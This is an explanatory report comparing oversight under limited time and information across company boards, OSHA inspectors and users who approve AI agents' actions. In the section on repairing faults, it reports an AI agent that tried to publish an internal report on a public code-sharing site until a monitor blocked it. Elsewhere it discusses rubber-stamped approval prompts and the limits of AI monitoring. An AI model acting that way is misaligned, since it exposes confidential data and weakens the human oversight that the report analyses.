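# Oversight with limited time and information, from company boards to AI monitors

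## What do boards, regulators and reviewers of AI agents have in common?

Oversight means that one party checks another's conduct and has the authority to correct it. A company's board oversees its executives by appointing the chief executive, approving the largest decisions and reviewing the accounts. Regulators oversee firms. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), for example, sends inspectors into workplaces to look for breaches of safety law. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Developers and lawmakers expect users to check what the agents do, which makes these users a newer kind of overseer.

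Boards, regulators and reviewers of AI agents can look at only a small part of the work they oversee, and they often understand it less well than the executives, firms or AI agents doing it.

### The principal-agent relation

Economists have a general model for such situations, in which a principal delegates to an agent, who acts on the principal's behalf. Since "agent" now also names a kind of AI system, "overseer" and "overseen party" are clearer terms for the two roles. In Arrow's (1984) *The Economics of Agency*, the overseen party chooses among several actions, the choice affects both parties, and the overseer decides beforehand how pay will depend on what the overseer can observe. The arrangement becomes difficult when the two have unequal information, which can happen in two ways.

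With hidden action, the overseer cannot see what the overseen party does, and cannot work it out from the result because luck also plays a part. A patient may recover, for example, even if the doctor was careless. Arrow also gives examples close to the situations of the board and the regulator, including shareholders who cannot observe managers in detail and a society that cannot fully monitor a polluter.

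With hidden information, the overseer may see the action but still be unable to judge it, because the party being overseen knows something the overseer does not. Arrow mentions a central planner who sets production targets for factories. Each factory knows its own capacity and has a reason to understate it, since a lower target is easier to meet.

Both problems carry over to AI agents. In a purchasing example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person sees that an AI agent has placed forty orders, but doesn't see the steps and reasoning behind them or the vendor's web page the agent relied on. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) describes a chief executive with no technical training who supervises a coding agent. The agent proposes to restructure the login software. When it inspects the code, it finds a latent bug that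 the change would expose, causing occasional login failures under heavy use. The chief executive can read the proposal but can't inspect the code, and will learn of the bug only when customers complain.

Such gaps cost money whether they are closed or left open. In 1976, the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling identified three costs of delegation: what the overseer spends on monitoring, what the overseen party spends on binding itself to good conduct, and the residual loss, which is the value lost because the overseen party still makes different decisions than the overseer would have. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats an AI agent's permissions as a way to adjust these costs. With wider permissions, the person has less to review, but more can go wrong.

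A rough way to tell a shortage of time from a shortage of information is to ask whether another hour would help. A director who receives a thick set of board papers the night before a meeting is short of time. The chief executive with the coding agent is short of information, since rereading the proposal for an hour would not reveal the bug. Supplying the missing information can also create a shortage of time. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) points out that a fully informed overseer would need access to every intermediate step of every AI agent, including tool calls, retrieved documents and reasoning, and would then have to process it all.

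### Three budgets

Directors of public companies in the United States each spend a little over 300 hours a year on a board, according to a late 2024 survey by the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD). *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom* (Sikora, 2025) compares this with fewer than 250 hours a decade earlier. Estimates vary a good deal. The executive-search firm Spencer Stuart put the average at 321 hours for a director's most complex board, including travel, but its 2024 survey gave 242. The average board has about ten members, so at 300 hours each they spend about 3,000 hours a year, roughly the working time of one and a half full-time employees. Members spend much of that time in the same meetings, so the board reviews less than it could if they each worked separately.

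Neither directors' hours nor the size of boards can grow much. Sikora notes that directors who put in far more time would raise doubts about their independence from management, and that average board size has hardly changed since at least 2017. Directors also want better information. *NACD Survey Uncovers 2025 Board Trends and Areas for Improvement* (Kierzek, 2025) reports that 58% of directors in the same NACD survey rated improving the quality of management's reporting as important or very important.

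OSHA's budget limits how many workplaces it can visit. The AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions that campaigns for stronger enforcement, publishes an annual count of OSHA's inspectors. The April 2026 edition, summarised in EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*, found 618 federal inspectors, enough to visit each workplace under federal OSHA once every 191 years. In 1991 it was once every 84 years. At the current pace, inspectors reach about 0.5% of workplaces a year. The federation has an interest in making the number look bad, but the calculation is simple. The 0.5% is an average and doesn't show which workplaces OSHA picks.

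Users of coding agents have little attention to give each decision. Many coding agents show an approval prompt, a request that a person allow one action, before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) estimates that such prompts ask developers to make "dozens or hundreds" of important security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Anthropic was announcing a replacement for the prompts, so it had a reason to stress the burden. But at one minute each, 200 prompts a day would take three hours and twenty minutes. A minute may also be too little. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that a proper judgement requires the user to follow the agent's plan, earlier actions and current state, and to assess each step as an expert in the task would.

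### Coverage and detection

Two numbers describe how far such a budget goes. Coverage is the share of all cases that the overseer looks at. The detection rate is the chance that looking at a faulty case reveals the fault. If the overseer chooses cases by lot, then on average

overall catch rate = coverage × detection rate,

where the overall catch rate is the share of all faulty cases that the overseer finds.

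An overseer who checks a random 2% of cases and recognises 60% of the faulty ones among them will catch, on average, 1.2% of all faulty cases (0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012). If 500 out of 10,000 cases are faulty, the 200 checked will include about 10 faulty ones, and the overseer will recognise about 6. The catch rate stays the same however many cases are faulty. With 1,000 faulty cases, the overseer would find about 12 and miss about 988.

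Random selection matters here because it gives faulty and sound cases the same chance of being checked. An overseer who uses warning signs to choose cases may check 2% of all cases but 10% of the faulty ones. The share of faulty cases caught is then 10% multiplied by the detection rate.

The identity distinguishes settings where oversight can look equally stretched. If inspectors chose workplaces at random and covered 0.5% of them a year, they would find only one faulty workplace in 200, even if they never missed a hazard. By contrast, a user who must answer every approval prompt nominally reviews 100% of the actions that trigger one, so the catch rate for those actions depends entirely on how well the user judges them.

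An overseer with a fixed budget cannot raise both coverage and the detection rate at once. Suppose the 200 checks in the example take one hour each. Checking 400 cases in the same 200 hours leaves half an hour for each, so the overseer will skip documents, ask fewer questions and miss faults that a full hour would have revealed. Coverage doubles to 4%. If the detection rate falls from 60% to 40%, the overall catch rate still rises from 1.2% to 1.6%. If the detection rate falls to 25%, the catch rate drops to 1.0%. The break-even point is 30%, half the original detection rate. Wider coverage therefore helps only where a quick check finds most of what a slow one would, as with a missing signature, and it lowers the catch rate where faults emerge late in a review.

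Patent examination offers evidence that shorter reviews change decisions. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office spend an average of 19 hours on an application, and they get less time per application as they rise in rank. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed individual examiners through a series of promotions and found that as their time shrank, they scrutinized applications less and granted more of them. Because the study compared each examiner with the same person earlier, lasting differences between lenient and strict examiners cannot explain the result. Frakes and Wasserman explain that the office presumes an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding grounds for refusal tends to grant the patent.

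### Formal and real authority

Patent examiners have the right to refuse an application, but when rushed they lack the knowledge to use it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) builds a general theory on this gap, distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what gets decided. Shareholders have formal authority over the board, the board over top executives, and executives over the divisions below them, but at each level the party above may do little more than approve what the party below proposes.

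In the model, an overseer and a subordinate face several possible projects that look alike until someone investigates. Each of them puts in effort and either learns everything about the projects or learns nothing. An informed overseer picks the project that suits the overseer best. An uninformed overseer hears the subordinate's proposal, which suits the subordinate best, and has to decide whether to accept it. Leaving aside wages, the overseer's expected payoff is

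E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − cost of effort.

Here E is the chance that the overseer becomes informed, e is the chance that the subordinate does, and B is the best project's value to the overseer. The factor α, between 0 and 1, is the share of B that the overseer can expect from the subordinate's favourite project, so it measures how well their interests agree. If α is above zero, an uninformed overseer "optimally rubber-stamps" the proposal, in Aghion and Tirole's phrase, because accepting it is better than rejecting it or guessing.

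Suppose an overseer formally makes every decision but fully understands only one in ten, while the subordinate fully understands eight in ten. The overseer then actually decides 10% of cases. In 72% (0.9 × 0.8), the subordinate's proposal goes through, and in the remaining 18% neither knows enough to act.

Several things shift real authority from overseers to their subordinates. An overseer with more subordinates can spend less effort on each. An urgent decision leaves less time to investigate, so the overseer is more likely to approve it after a cursory look. An overseer who trusts subordinates to make good proposals also gains less from checking them. Aghion and Tirole mention directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives, and then usually have no choice but to approve it.

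Ratifying is sensible in this model partly because Aghion and Tirole assume that even the subordinate's favourite project leaves the overseer no worse off than doing nothing. That assumption is a poor fit for an AI agent about to delete a database. Aghion and Tirole also consider the case where one option would do real harm, and find that formal authority still has some effect. If the subordinate can produce evidence that the overseer can verify, the overseer can withhold consent until that evidence rules out the harmful option. Users cannot do this when an approval prompt shows only a command, with no proof of what it will do. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so users may still be reading the prompts, but their formal authority seldom changes what happens.

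### Finding, deterring and repairing

Catching faults is the most visible part of an overseer's work, and the overall catch rate measures only that part. Oversight can also deter faults. If executives expect an audit, some will never falsify the accounts, and the frauds they decide against are not counted in the catch rate. So an inspector who finds few violations may be missing them, or may have frightened firms into compliance.

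More checking does not always improve conduct, however. Aghion and Tirole say the effect depends on whether both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong. Both sides know this in cases of embezzlement or tax evasion, and closer checking makes people behave better. But when a subordinate's task is to search for a good project, they have less reason to search if they expect the overseer to overrule any proposal. A board that questions everything may thus reduce both fraud and initiative.

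Oversight can also repair faults that it did not deter, but an alarm does good only if someone then stops or corrects the fault. Anthropic describes a case inside the company in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An AI monitor, a system that checks an AI agent's actions and can block them, blocked the upload and asked the user what to do next. Anthropic says the agent usually finds a safer route after such a block or asks for permission. The block had to come before publication, because a reviewer who found the published report a week later could not have made its contents secret again.

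### Where the settings differ

Overseeing AI agents differs from the work of boards and regulators most in speed. A board usually has days or weeks before a large decision takes effect, and many workplace hazards persist long enough for an inspector to find them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that AI agents can act at superhuman speed and scale, sometimes in interacting groups, and that some of their actions are irreversible, so an emergency stop or a rollback may come too late.

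The number of decisions also differs. A board votes on relatively few matters, each large. Federal and state inspectors together are responsible for 12 million workplaces, according to EHS Today. The person in charge of a single AI agent may be able to follow it closely, but with hundreds of agents, the task becomes deciding which ones to scrutinize at all, according to *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026).

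Penalties work on executives and firms because both have something to lose. An executive can lose a bonus or a job, and a firm can be fined, though the average federal OSHA fine for a serious violation was only $4,678 in fiscal year 2025. An AI agent has no salary, and although its developer can retrain it and its user can take away permissions, it does not necessarily fear either the way a manager fears dismissal. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on systems whose decisions people cannot interpret. How much rare checks influence an AI agent's behaviour is therefore an open question, while for firms there is at least a long record to study.

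Overseers also differ in expertise. Safety inspectors are specialists in what they inspect. Directors tend to be generalists, and the share who list technological skills in their biographies has risen by only a few percentage points in recent years, according to Sikora. Users of AI agents range from expert programmers to people who could not have done the task themselves. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the user is also the one who wants the work finished. Unlike an inspector who halts a factory's production line, a developer who refuses to approve an agent's command delays their own project.

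## How much do boards of directors catch?

Measuring what share of problems a board catches is hard because it requires counting the ones the board missed. A company may avoid scandal because its board is alert or because there was nothing to catch. Researchers have therefore studied what directors do in meetings and what happens to companies when their directors suddenly have less time for them. Lawsuits after disasters also provide detailed accounts of what particular boards knew beforehand.

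### Inside the boardroom

Boards rarely let outsiders read their minutes. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) uses uncensored minutes from eleven Israeli companies in which the state held large stakes. The minutes cover a year at each company between 2007 and 2009, for a total of 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. Schwartz-Ziv coded each of the 2,459 issues that came up, noting for example whether the board followed the chief executive's proposal and whether it asked for more information.

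About 67% of the issues were supervisory, a category that includes audits, financial reports, contracts and staff matters but not budgets, business projects or strategy. Strategy accounted for only 1% of issues. When a board had to make a decision, management presented a single option 99% of the time. Boards asked for further information or an update on 8% of issues and took an initiative of their own on 8.1%. An initiative could be as small as changing some details of a lease before approving it.

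The boards studied in the journal version of *What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) rarely voted against the chief executive. The rate of disagreement, including partial disagreement, was 2.5% overall, 4.5% on personnel and benefits, and only 1% on business issues. The abstract of the 2011 working paper puts disagreement at 3.3%, but the body of that paper gives this figure as the share of votes that were not unanimous.

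Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach conclude that boards are "active monitors". In 63% of meetings, the board asked for information, took an initiative or departed from the chief executive's proposal at least once. Votes understate disagreement, because directors tend to settle their differences before voting. During the year, four of the eleven companies replaced their chief executive or were doing so, and in at least two cases the board had pushed out an executive who seemed to the public to be leaving voluntarily. One of these executives was good at launching projects but poor at running daily operations, and stopped giving the board the operating figures as they got worse. After many months the directors agreed that the company needed someone else, and some told the executive, who found another job.

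The same data also fit a less flattering view. Myles Mace concluded from interviews in 1971 that directors do not usually ask discerning questions, and Arch Patton and John Baker wrote in 1987 that they "refuse to rock the boat". The 63% figure is high partly because an average meeting covered six issues. The boards did one of the three things on only 19.2% of issues. If they had picked that share of issues at random, they would have acted at least once in about 72% of six-issue meetings, so even this low rate per issue could produce the 63%.

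Boards let through some of the largest decisions. When one company lost a major strategic partner, the chief executive negotiated with possible replacements, chose one and then told the board. The board's only vote came two meetings later, on the legal papers. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the chief executive had the real authority. Boards did not always want more of that authority. One board had to choose between two sets of accounting assumptions, and the choice would greatly change the company's results. The directors refused for months and told the disputing parties to agree on one set.

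Voting records are a poor measure of how carefully a board has examined a proposal, because quick and careful approvals both count as agreement with the chief executive. At two of the companies, the chief executive asked the board to approve a costly early-retirement plan. One gave a total cost without explaining what it included, and the board approved the plan almost at once. The other gave detailed figures, but the directors still wanted to know which employees would qualify and who would replace them. They approved the plan at the next meeting, after they had the answers.

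The minutes measure how active boards are, not how much they catch. A board that approves 97.5% of proposals may be missing faults or deterring them. The minutes also leave out conversations between meetings. These directors had unusually weak incentives. Ministers appointed them, their reappointment did not depend on the company's performance, and they earned between $185 and $350 a meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect better-paid directors at private companies to be more active.

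### What happens when directors are distracted

If companies do worse when their directors pay less attention, then boards must catch or prevent some problems. To test this, researchers look for events that take up a director's time but have nothing to do with the director's ability or the company under study. Comparing directors who sit on many boards with directors who sit on one would be simpler, but it could mislead. Companies compete for talented directors, so the busiest may also be the best, and their talent could hide the harm done by their lack of time.

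*Distracted Directors* (Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel, 2014) uses directors' deaths to study what happens when other directors have less time for oversight. Suppose a director of firm A dies. Colleagues who served on the same committee take over some of the work, which leaves them less time for their seats on other boards, say at firm B. Firm A directors who shared no committee with the dead director also hold outside seats, say at firm C, but their workload hardly changes. Comparing B with C removes the effect of anything the directors of firm A have in common, such as talent or good connections.

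Falato and colleagues studied 633 independent directors who died between 1988 and 2007 and whose colleagues also sat on other boards, which gave a sample of 2,551 linked firms. (Independent directors have no other significant ties to the company.) When the death was sudden, the shares of firms like B fell by 1.55% on average. Those of firms like C rose by 0.19%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The difference of 1.74 percentage points is about $17 million for a company with a market value of $1 billion. The loss was greater when the directors were already busy and when the link was through an audit committee, which probably has the most demanding work. The researchers repeated the test with 189 deaths of chief executives and found a somewhat larger effect in a smaller sample.

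A fall in the share price shows that investors expect worse oversight, though they could be wrong. The firms' later conduct partly supports their expectation. Falato and colleagues found that at firms like B, the quality of reported earnings declined and chief executives extracted more pay.

Deaths are rare, but *How Valuable are Independent Directors?* (Masulis and Zhang, 2018) examined more common distractions. Some were personal, such as a serious illness or a major national or international award. Others came from another company where the director had an important role, such as a merger, a fraud investigation or a change of chief executive. A director counted as distracted if the event took up most of the company's financial year, or at least a quarter of it for an illness. Among US companies in the S&P 1500 index from 2000 to 2013, 21.9% of independent directors were distracted in a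 typical year, which is about two on a board with nine independent directors.

Distracted directors were 1.2 percentage points more likely to miss at least a quarter of board meetings. When the share of distracted directors rose by one standard deviation, return on assets fell by 2.9% of its median value. The logarithm of Tobin's Q, the ratio of a firm's market value to the replacement cost of its assets, fell by 3.76%. Accounting quality suffered mainly when distracted directors sat on the audit committee, and acquisitions were less profitable mainly when distracted directors had acquisition experience.

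Trouble at another company is a less reliable natural experiment than a death, because a poor director may have caused trouble at both companies. *When asking a busy person can backfire*, from the W. P. Carey School of Business, describes research with this weakness. The research counted directors as distracted when their own employer's shares did badly, and found that market value fell by about 6% at the companies on whose boards they sat. Masulis and Zhang guarded against this problem by repeating their analysis with only personal events and events unrelated to poor performance, and their results held.

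Wang and Verwijmeren (2018), in *Director attention and firm value*, avoided it by using shocks to whole industries, which a single director can hardly cause. They divided the economy into 49 industries and, for each quarter, picked out up to ten whose share prices were most unusually volatile. A director's distraction score at a given company is

sum over the director's other boards of (weight × shock),

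where the shock is 1 if the other company belongs to a different industry that was among the volatile ones, and 0 if not. The weight is the other company's market value divided by that of the company under study, up to a maximum of 1, since directors give more time to their more prestigious seats. A director of a $2 billion retailer who also sits on the board of a $1 billion carmaker would score 0.5 at the retailer during a turbulent quarter for cars. The company's score is the average over all its outside directors.

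Among companies with any distraction, the mean score was 0.21, about the same as for a board of ten outside directors where two scored 1 and the rest scored 0. That level was associated with a 3.3% lower Tobin's Q and quarterly share returns 0.72 percentage points lower than with no distraction. Good and bad news in the other industry had the same effect, so the shock itself was probably not spreading from one company to the other.

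Few distracted directors stop coming to meetings. In Wang and Verwijmeren's data, only about 2% of directors attended fewer than three quarters of meetings in a year, and a typical rise in distraction increased that share to 2.2%. Most of the lost value must come from directors who attend but contribute less, perhaps because they prepare less or talk less with management between meetings.

It is less clear what the missing attention would have prevented. Wang and Verwijmeren found that companies with distracted boards invested less and announced fewer takeovers, but that those takeovers did not destroy value. They infer that attentive directors mainly keep managers from slacking off. Masulis and Zhang found that acquisitions were less profitable when directors were distracted, which suggests that attentive directors also stop bad deals or improve them. Directors also give advice, so some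 of the loss could come from missing advice. But Masulis and Zhang found no significant effect from distracting outside directors with business ties to the company, who can advise but are not credible monitors.

These studies give good evidence that directors' attention matters, and the weaker accounts at companies with distracted audit committees suggest that attention helps partly by catching or preventing faults. But the studies don't show what share of serious faults boards catch, because distraction could cause a similar loss in value whether an attentive board catches 10% of them or 60%.

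### When busy boards do well

Busy directors can help a company that needs advice more than supervision. In *Better directors or distracted directors?*, Ferris, Jayaraman and Liao studied companies outside the United States from 1999 to 2012 and found that about 70% had busy boards. These companies had lower profits and lower market values relative to their book values, but among younger companies the effect reversed. Laura Field, Michelle Lowry and Anuradha Mkrtchyan found something similar in 2013 for companies newly listed on US stock markets. Ferris and colleagues think the effect reversed because young companies benefit from directors' contacts and experience, while older companies need less advice and more monitoring. Talented directors may also choose promising young companies, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from deaths or industry shocks. Still, it suggests that a limit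 on board seats, which about three quarters of the largest US companies have adopted, could be a mistake for a start-up.

Directors can also be busy because they sit on several committees of the same board. In *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?* (2009), Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash studied S&P 1500 companies from 1998 to 2006. Boards monitored better when most of their independent directors served on at least two of the three main committees (audit, pay and nominations). These boards were more likely to replace a chief executive after poor results, their executives' pay exceeded the norm by less, and their companies manipulated earnings less. Directors who serve on several committees may see more of the company and so notice more.

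But the same boards seem to have given worse advice. When their companies announced an acquisition, the share-price reaction was 1.5 percentage points lower than at other companies. Firm value was also lower, by about 2 percentage points at simple companies and about 12 at complex ones, which need more strategic advice. Faleye and colleagues argue that directors give each company a roughly fixed amount of time, so extra committee work leaves less time for strategy. They add that directors who have to choose will favour monitoring, because that is where they fear being sued.

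### The Caremark duty

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose Court of Chancery hears most disputes about directors' duties. Shareholders there can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it, under a standard from a 1996 ruling, *In re Caremark*. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up and follow a reporting system that brings legal compliance and other central risks to their attention. They must also not knowingly ignore red flags, which are warnings so clear that ignoring them amounts to bad faith.

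Bad faith is much harder to prove than carelessness. Shareholders must show that directors consciously disregarded their responsibilities, and even gross negligence is not enough, as Yim, Cohen and Weiden explain in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*. A director who skims a safety report and misses the crucial page has not breached this duty. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes William Allen, the judge who decided *Caremark*, calling such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

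For two decades courts almost always dismissed these suits at the start. That began to change in 2019 with *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case about the ice-cream maker Blue Bell. In 2015 a listeria outbreak in Blue Bell's products killed three people and led to a total recall that nearly bankrupted the company. Blue Bell had its own food-safety testing programme and used an outside laboratory. According to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*, the board met monthly and heard regular reports on operations, which sometimes touched on food safety, but the minutes give no details of any discussion of it. The directors knew of no red flags before the outbreak.

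The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit because the board had received reports on operations, according to a summary on JD Supra. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed the dismissal, according to Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019), and let the shareholder try to prove that the board had no system of its own for overseeing food safety. The directors' ignorance of the warnings did not protect them, because a working system might have brought those warnings to them.

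The case did not reach trial until 2026, and it was the first *Caremark* claim ever tried. The company's insurance is part of the reason it went to trial. Insurers have paid to settle such claims at many other companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026). The trial ended in late March. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for the directors as very likely, although their testimony had raised doubts in court about whether Blue Bell had a proper reporting system. The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

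### Boeing's door plug

Boeing's board has faced two such suits before the same judge, Morgan Zurn, with opposite results. After two 737 MAXs crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing hundreds of people, shareholders alleged that the board had no system for reporting on aircraft safety or had ignored a warning sign. Zurn let that suit proceed in 2021 (Legal Newsline, *Boeing's board faces liability for billions lost after 737 Max crashes*), and it ended in one of the largest settlements of its kind. After the crashes, the board created a committee of independent directors with relevant expertise to oversee aircraft safety, and management began reporting to it, according to Wachtell Lipton (2026).

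In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight. The aircraft landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. Investigators found that workers had removed the four bolts holding the plug so they could reach defective rivets, and had not put the bolts back. The workers kept no record of the removal and closed the plug without a quality inspection. The aviation regulator later audited Boeing and listed 97 alleged rule violations.

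Two Ohio public pension funds led a new suit, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026), which Zurn dismissed on August 13, 2026. The funds had obtained the board's internal papers and used them to describe, over 95 pages, warnings that the directors had allegedly ignored. Zurn concluded from the same papers that the board had received regular safety reports and tracked management's response. Treating nearly every update as a warning would turn thorough reporting into evidence against the directors, and Zurn agreed with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, by Boeing's lawyers Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, notes that the court regarded the alleged warnings as "yellow flags" at most.

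According to Yim and colleagues, a warning counts as a red flag only if the directors saw it and it made the need to act unmistakable. It must also have pointed to misconduct similar to what later caused the harm, and not to an ordinary business risk. Few warnings meet all of these conditions, because reports to a board are usually too general to match a specific accident.

One of the rejected warnings came close to the actual fault. In 2022 and 2023, the directors received compliance reports about years-old problems with "stamping" (certifying that a manufacturing step is complete and keeping records when workers remove and replace parts). A missing record of a removed part was among the failures behind the blowout, on an aircraft that had left the factory without its bolts. Zurn held that the reports did not show that the board needed to act, and that Boeing had in any case been very attentive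 to the problem, even though its efforts had brought no meaningful improvement.

Delaware judges thus ask whether a board had a system and whether it responded in good faith to what the system reported. A board that had a reasonable system and made an honest effort to use it could miss nearly every serious fault and still meet the standard. One reason for this standard is that directors with a few hundred hours a year cannot guarantee that they will find a missing bolt, and few people would serve if they had to pay for every fault they missed. But the standard gives directors more reason to set up committees and document their follow-up than to check whether the reports they get are complete or the remedies work.

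Directors who learn of a problem can still face liability if they respond badly enough. In a 2025 case about Regions Bank, which Yim and colleagues contrast with Boeing's, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick let a suit proceed because of how the directors had allegedly responded after a former executive complained of illegal practices. McCormick accepted that several warnings could together amount to a red flag, even if none did alone. The directors had the information they needed, but the bank took a year and a half to end the practices, allegedly so that it could first plan how to replace the revenue.

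## How much do regulators catch, and does it matter whom they inspect?

Regulators, like boards, rarely know what share of problems they catch. But some agencies choose a portion of their inspections at random, which lets researchers compare workplaces selected for inspection with similar ones that were not. The comparison shows how much harm an inspection prevents, but not what share of violations the inspector found.

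### Random inspections in California

In 1993 a new mandate required California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, to make some of its inspections at random. The mandate was meant to improve compliance, but it also removed a source of bias in earlier research. Cal/OSHA usually inspects a workplace after a complaint or an accident. A workplace that has just had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, even without an inspection, so a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute some of that improvement to the inspection.

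*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 eligible workplaces that were not chosen, pairing them by industry and region. The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of employers' own logs, because employers tend to keep fuller logs after an inspection, so recorded injuries can rise even when actual injuries fall.

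Over the four years after an inspection, injury claims were 9.4% lower and their cost was 26% lower than at the matched workplaces, according to Harvard Business School's announcement of the study. That saved about $355,000 per firm. Small and large claims both fell, so the inspections prevented more than minor injuries.

Critics often say that safety regulation eliminates jobs, so the researchers also checked for effects on employment, payroll, sales, credit ratings and whether firms stayed in business. They detected none, and Levine (2012) told Congress that they had found no effect on wages either. With only 818 firms, the study could have missed a small loss, but it would probably have detected a large one.

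The study was not quite a randomised trial, because the researchers knew which firms Cal/OSHA had drawn but not the full pool, so they had to pick the comparison firms themselves. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip firms on their list, and a skipped firm could have ended up in the comparison group. The US Department of Labor, which reviewed the study under its original title, rates the causal evidence "moderate" for this reason. It adds that the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a hidden difference between them less likely.

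### The federal lottery

Federal OSHA's records allowed a larger test with a proper control group. From 1999 to 2014, its Site-Specific Targeting programme inspected workplaces with high injury rates. Each year OSHA surveyed tens of thousands of workplaces in hazardous industries, then put about 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 or so on a secondary list. Many of OSHA's 81 area offices could not visit every workplace on a list, so each of those offices entered the number it could manage and software chose that many at random.

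*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used the draws from 2001 to 2010 and found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. A serious injury here is one that keeps a worker off work for at least a day.

The difference between the two groups in the lottery was smaller, between 3% and 4%. Inspectors never reached about a fifth of the workplaces that the software drew, and within four years they had visited 28% of the ones it passed over, often because these came up again in a later year. Being drawn therefore raised a workplace's chance of inspection by much less than 100 percentage points, so Johnson and colleagues scaled up the 3% to 4% difference to estimate the effect of an actual inspection.

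It is debatable how far to scale up the estimate. Arnold Ventures, a foundation that funded the research, reviewed the analysis that the researchers had specified in advance. Its review, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, estimates only 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection over four years and calls the result "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence". If inspections had no effect, a difference that large would still turn up about 7% of the time. The 0.8 figure is conservative because it doesn't adjust for later inspections in the control group. Johnson and colleagues also found that workplaces just above the injury rates that put them on a list had about 7% fewer serious injuries the following year than those just below. So inspections very probably prevent injuries, but the number prevented per visit could be well below 2.4.

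Even the lower figure, 0.8 injuries prevented per inspection, would justify the expense to OSHA. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the researchers' estimate that an inspection has a social benefit of about $125,000, roughly 35 times what it costs OSHA. They valued a serious injury at about $54,000, including medical care and lost wages. At the lower figure, the benefit would be about $43,000, or about 12 times the cost of around $3,400. Neither ratio includes what employers spent on making the workplace safer.

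The national effect is much smaller than these ratios suggest, because inspectors visit so few workplaces. At the current pace of about 0.5% a year, about 2.5% of workplaces will have had an inspection in the past five years. If each has 9% fewer serious injuries as a result, and they are otherwise typical, inspections prevent about 0.2% of all serious injuries (0.025 × 0.09). Workplaces on OSHA's lists had three to six times the average injury rate, so visiting only such places could raise the figure to around 1%. Any larger benefit would have to come from firms that improve without a visit.

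### The most dangerous sites and the most responsive ones

OSHA's programme chose workplaces by their injury rate two years earlier. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, by the same three researchers in The Regulatory Review, explains why this can waste inspections. A workplace with a bad record may have become safer since. One that is still dangerous may not improve after an inspection, perhaps because its managers ignore the findings or the remaining hazards are hard to remove.

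What a visit achieves at a given workplace is

injuries averted = injuries expected without an inspection − injuries expected with one.

Suppose a foundry is expected to have 40 serious injuries over five years, and an inspection would prevent 2% of them. A warehouse is expected to have 20, and an inspection would prevent 15%. Inspecting the foundry would prevent 0.8 injuries and inspecting the warehouse would prevent 3, so a regulator that wants to prevent the most injuries should visit the warehouse, even though the foundry is more dangerous.

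It is easier to predict how many injuries a workplace will have than how many an inspection would prevent. Researchers can eventually see how many injuries occur at a workplace OSHA doesn't inspect, but they can't see how many the same workplace would have had with an inspection. The lottery solves this by creating similar groups of inspected and uninspected workplaces to compare. Johnson and colleagues used a machine-learning method called a causal forest to find combinations of characteristics (such as industry, size and past injuries) for which the difference in injuries between drawn and undrawn workplaces was especially large. To avoid mistaking chance patterns for real ones, they built the model on half of the data and tested it on the other half, and repeated this with 250 different splits.

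They then estimated what would have happened if OSHA had made the same number of inspections but chosen the sites differently. Inspecting the sites with the most injuries over the previous four years would have prevented 1.9 times as many injuries as the actual programme. The figure rose to 2.1 times for the sites with the most predicted injuries, and 2.2 times for those where an inspection was expected to help most. They estimated that up to 16,000 fewer workers would have been injured over the decade.

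The results for danger and responsiveness are close because even an average percentage reduction averts many injuries at a site that would otherwise have many. Size probably matters too, because OSHA ranked workplaces by injuries per 100 full-time workers, while the prediction models rank them by number of injuries. A 9% reduction averts 4.5 injuries at a plant with 50 expected injuries, but only about half an injury at a small workshop with six, even if the workshop has the higher injury rate.

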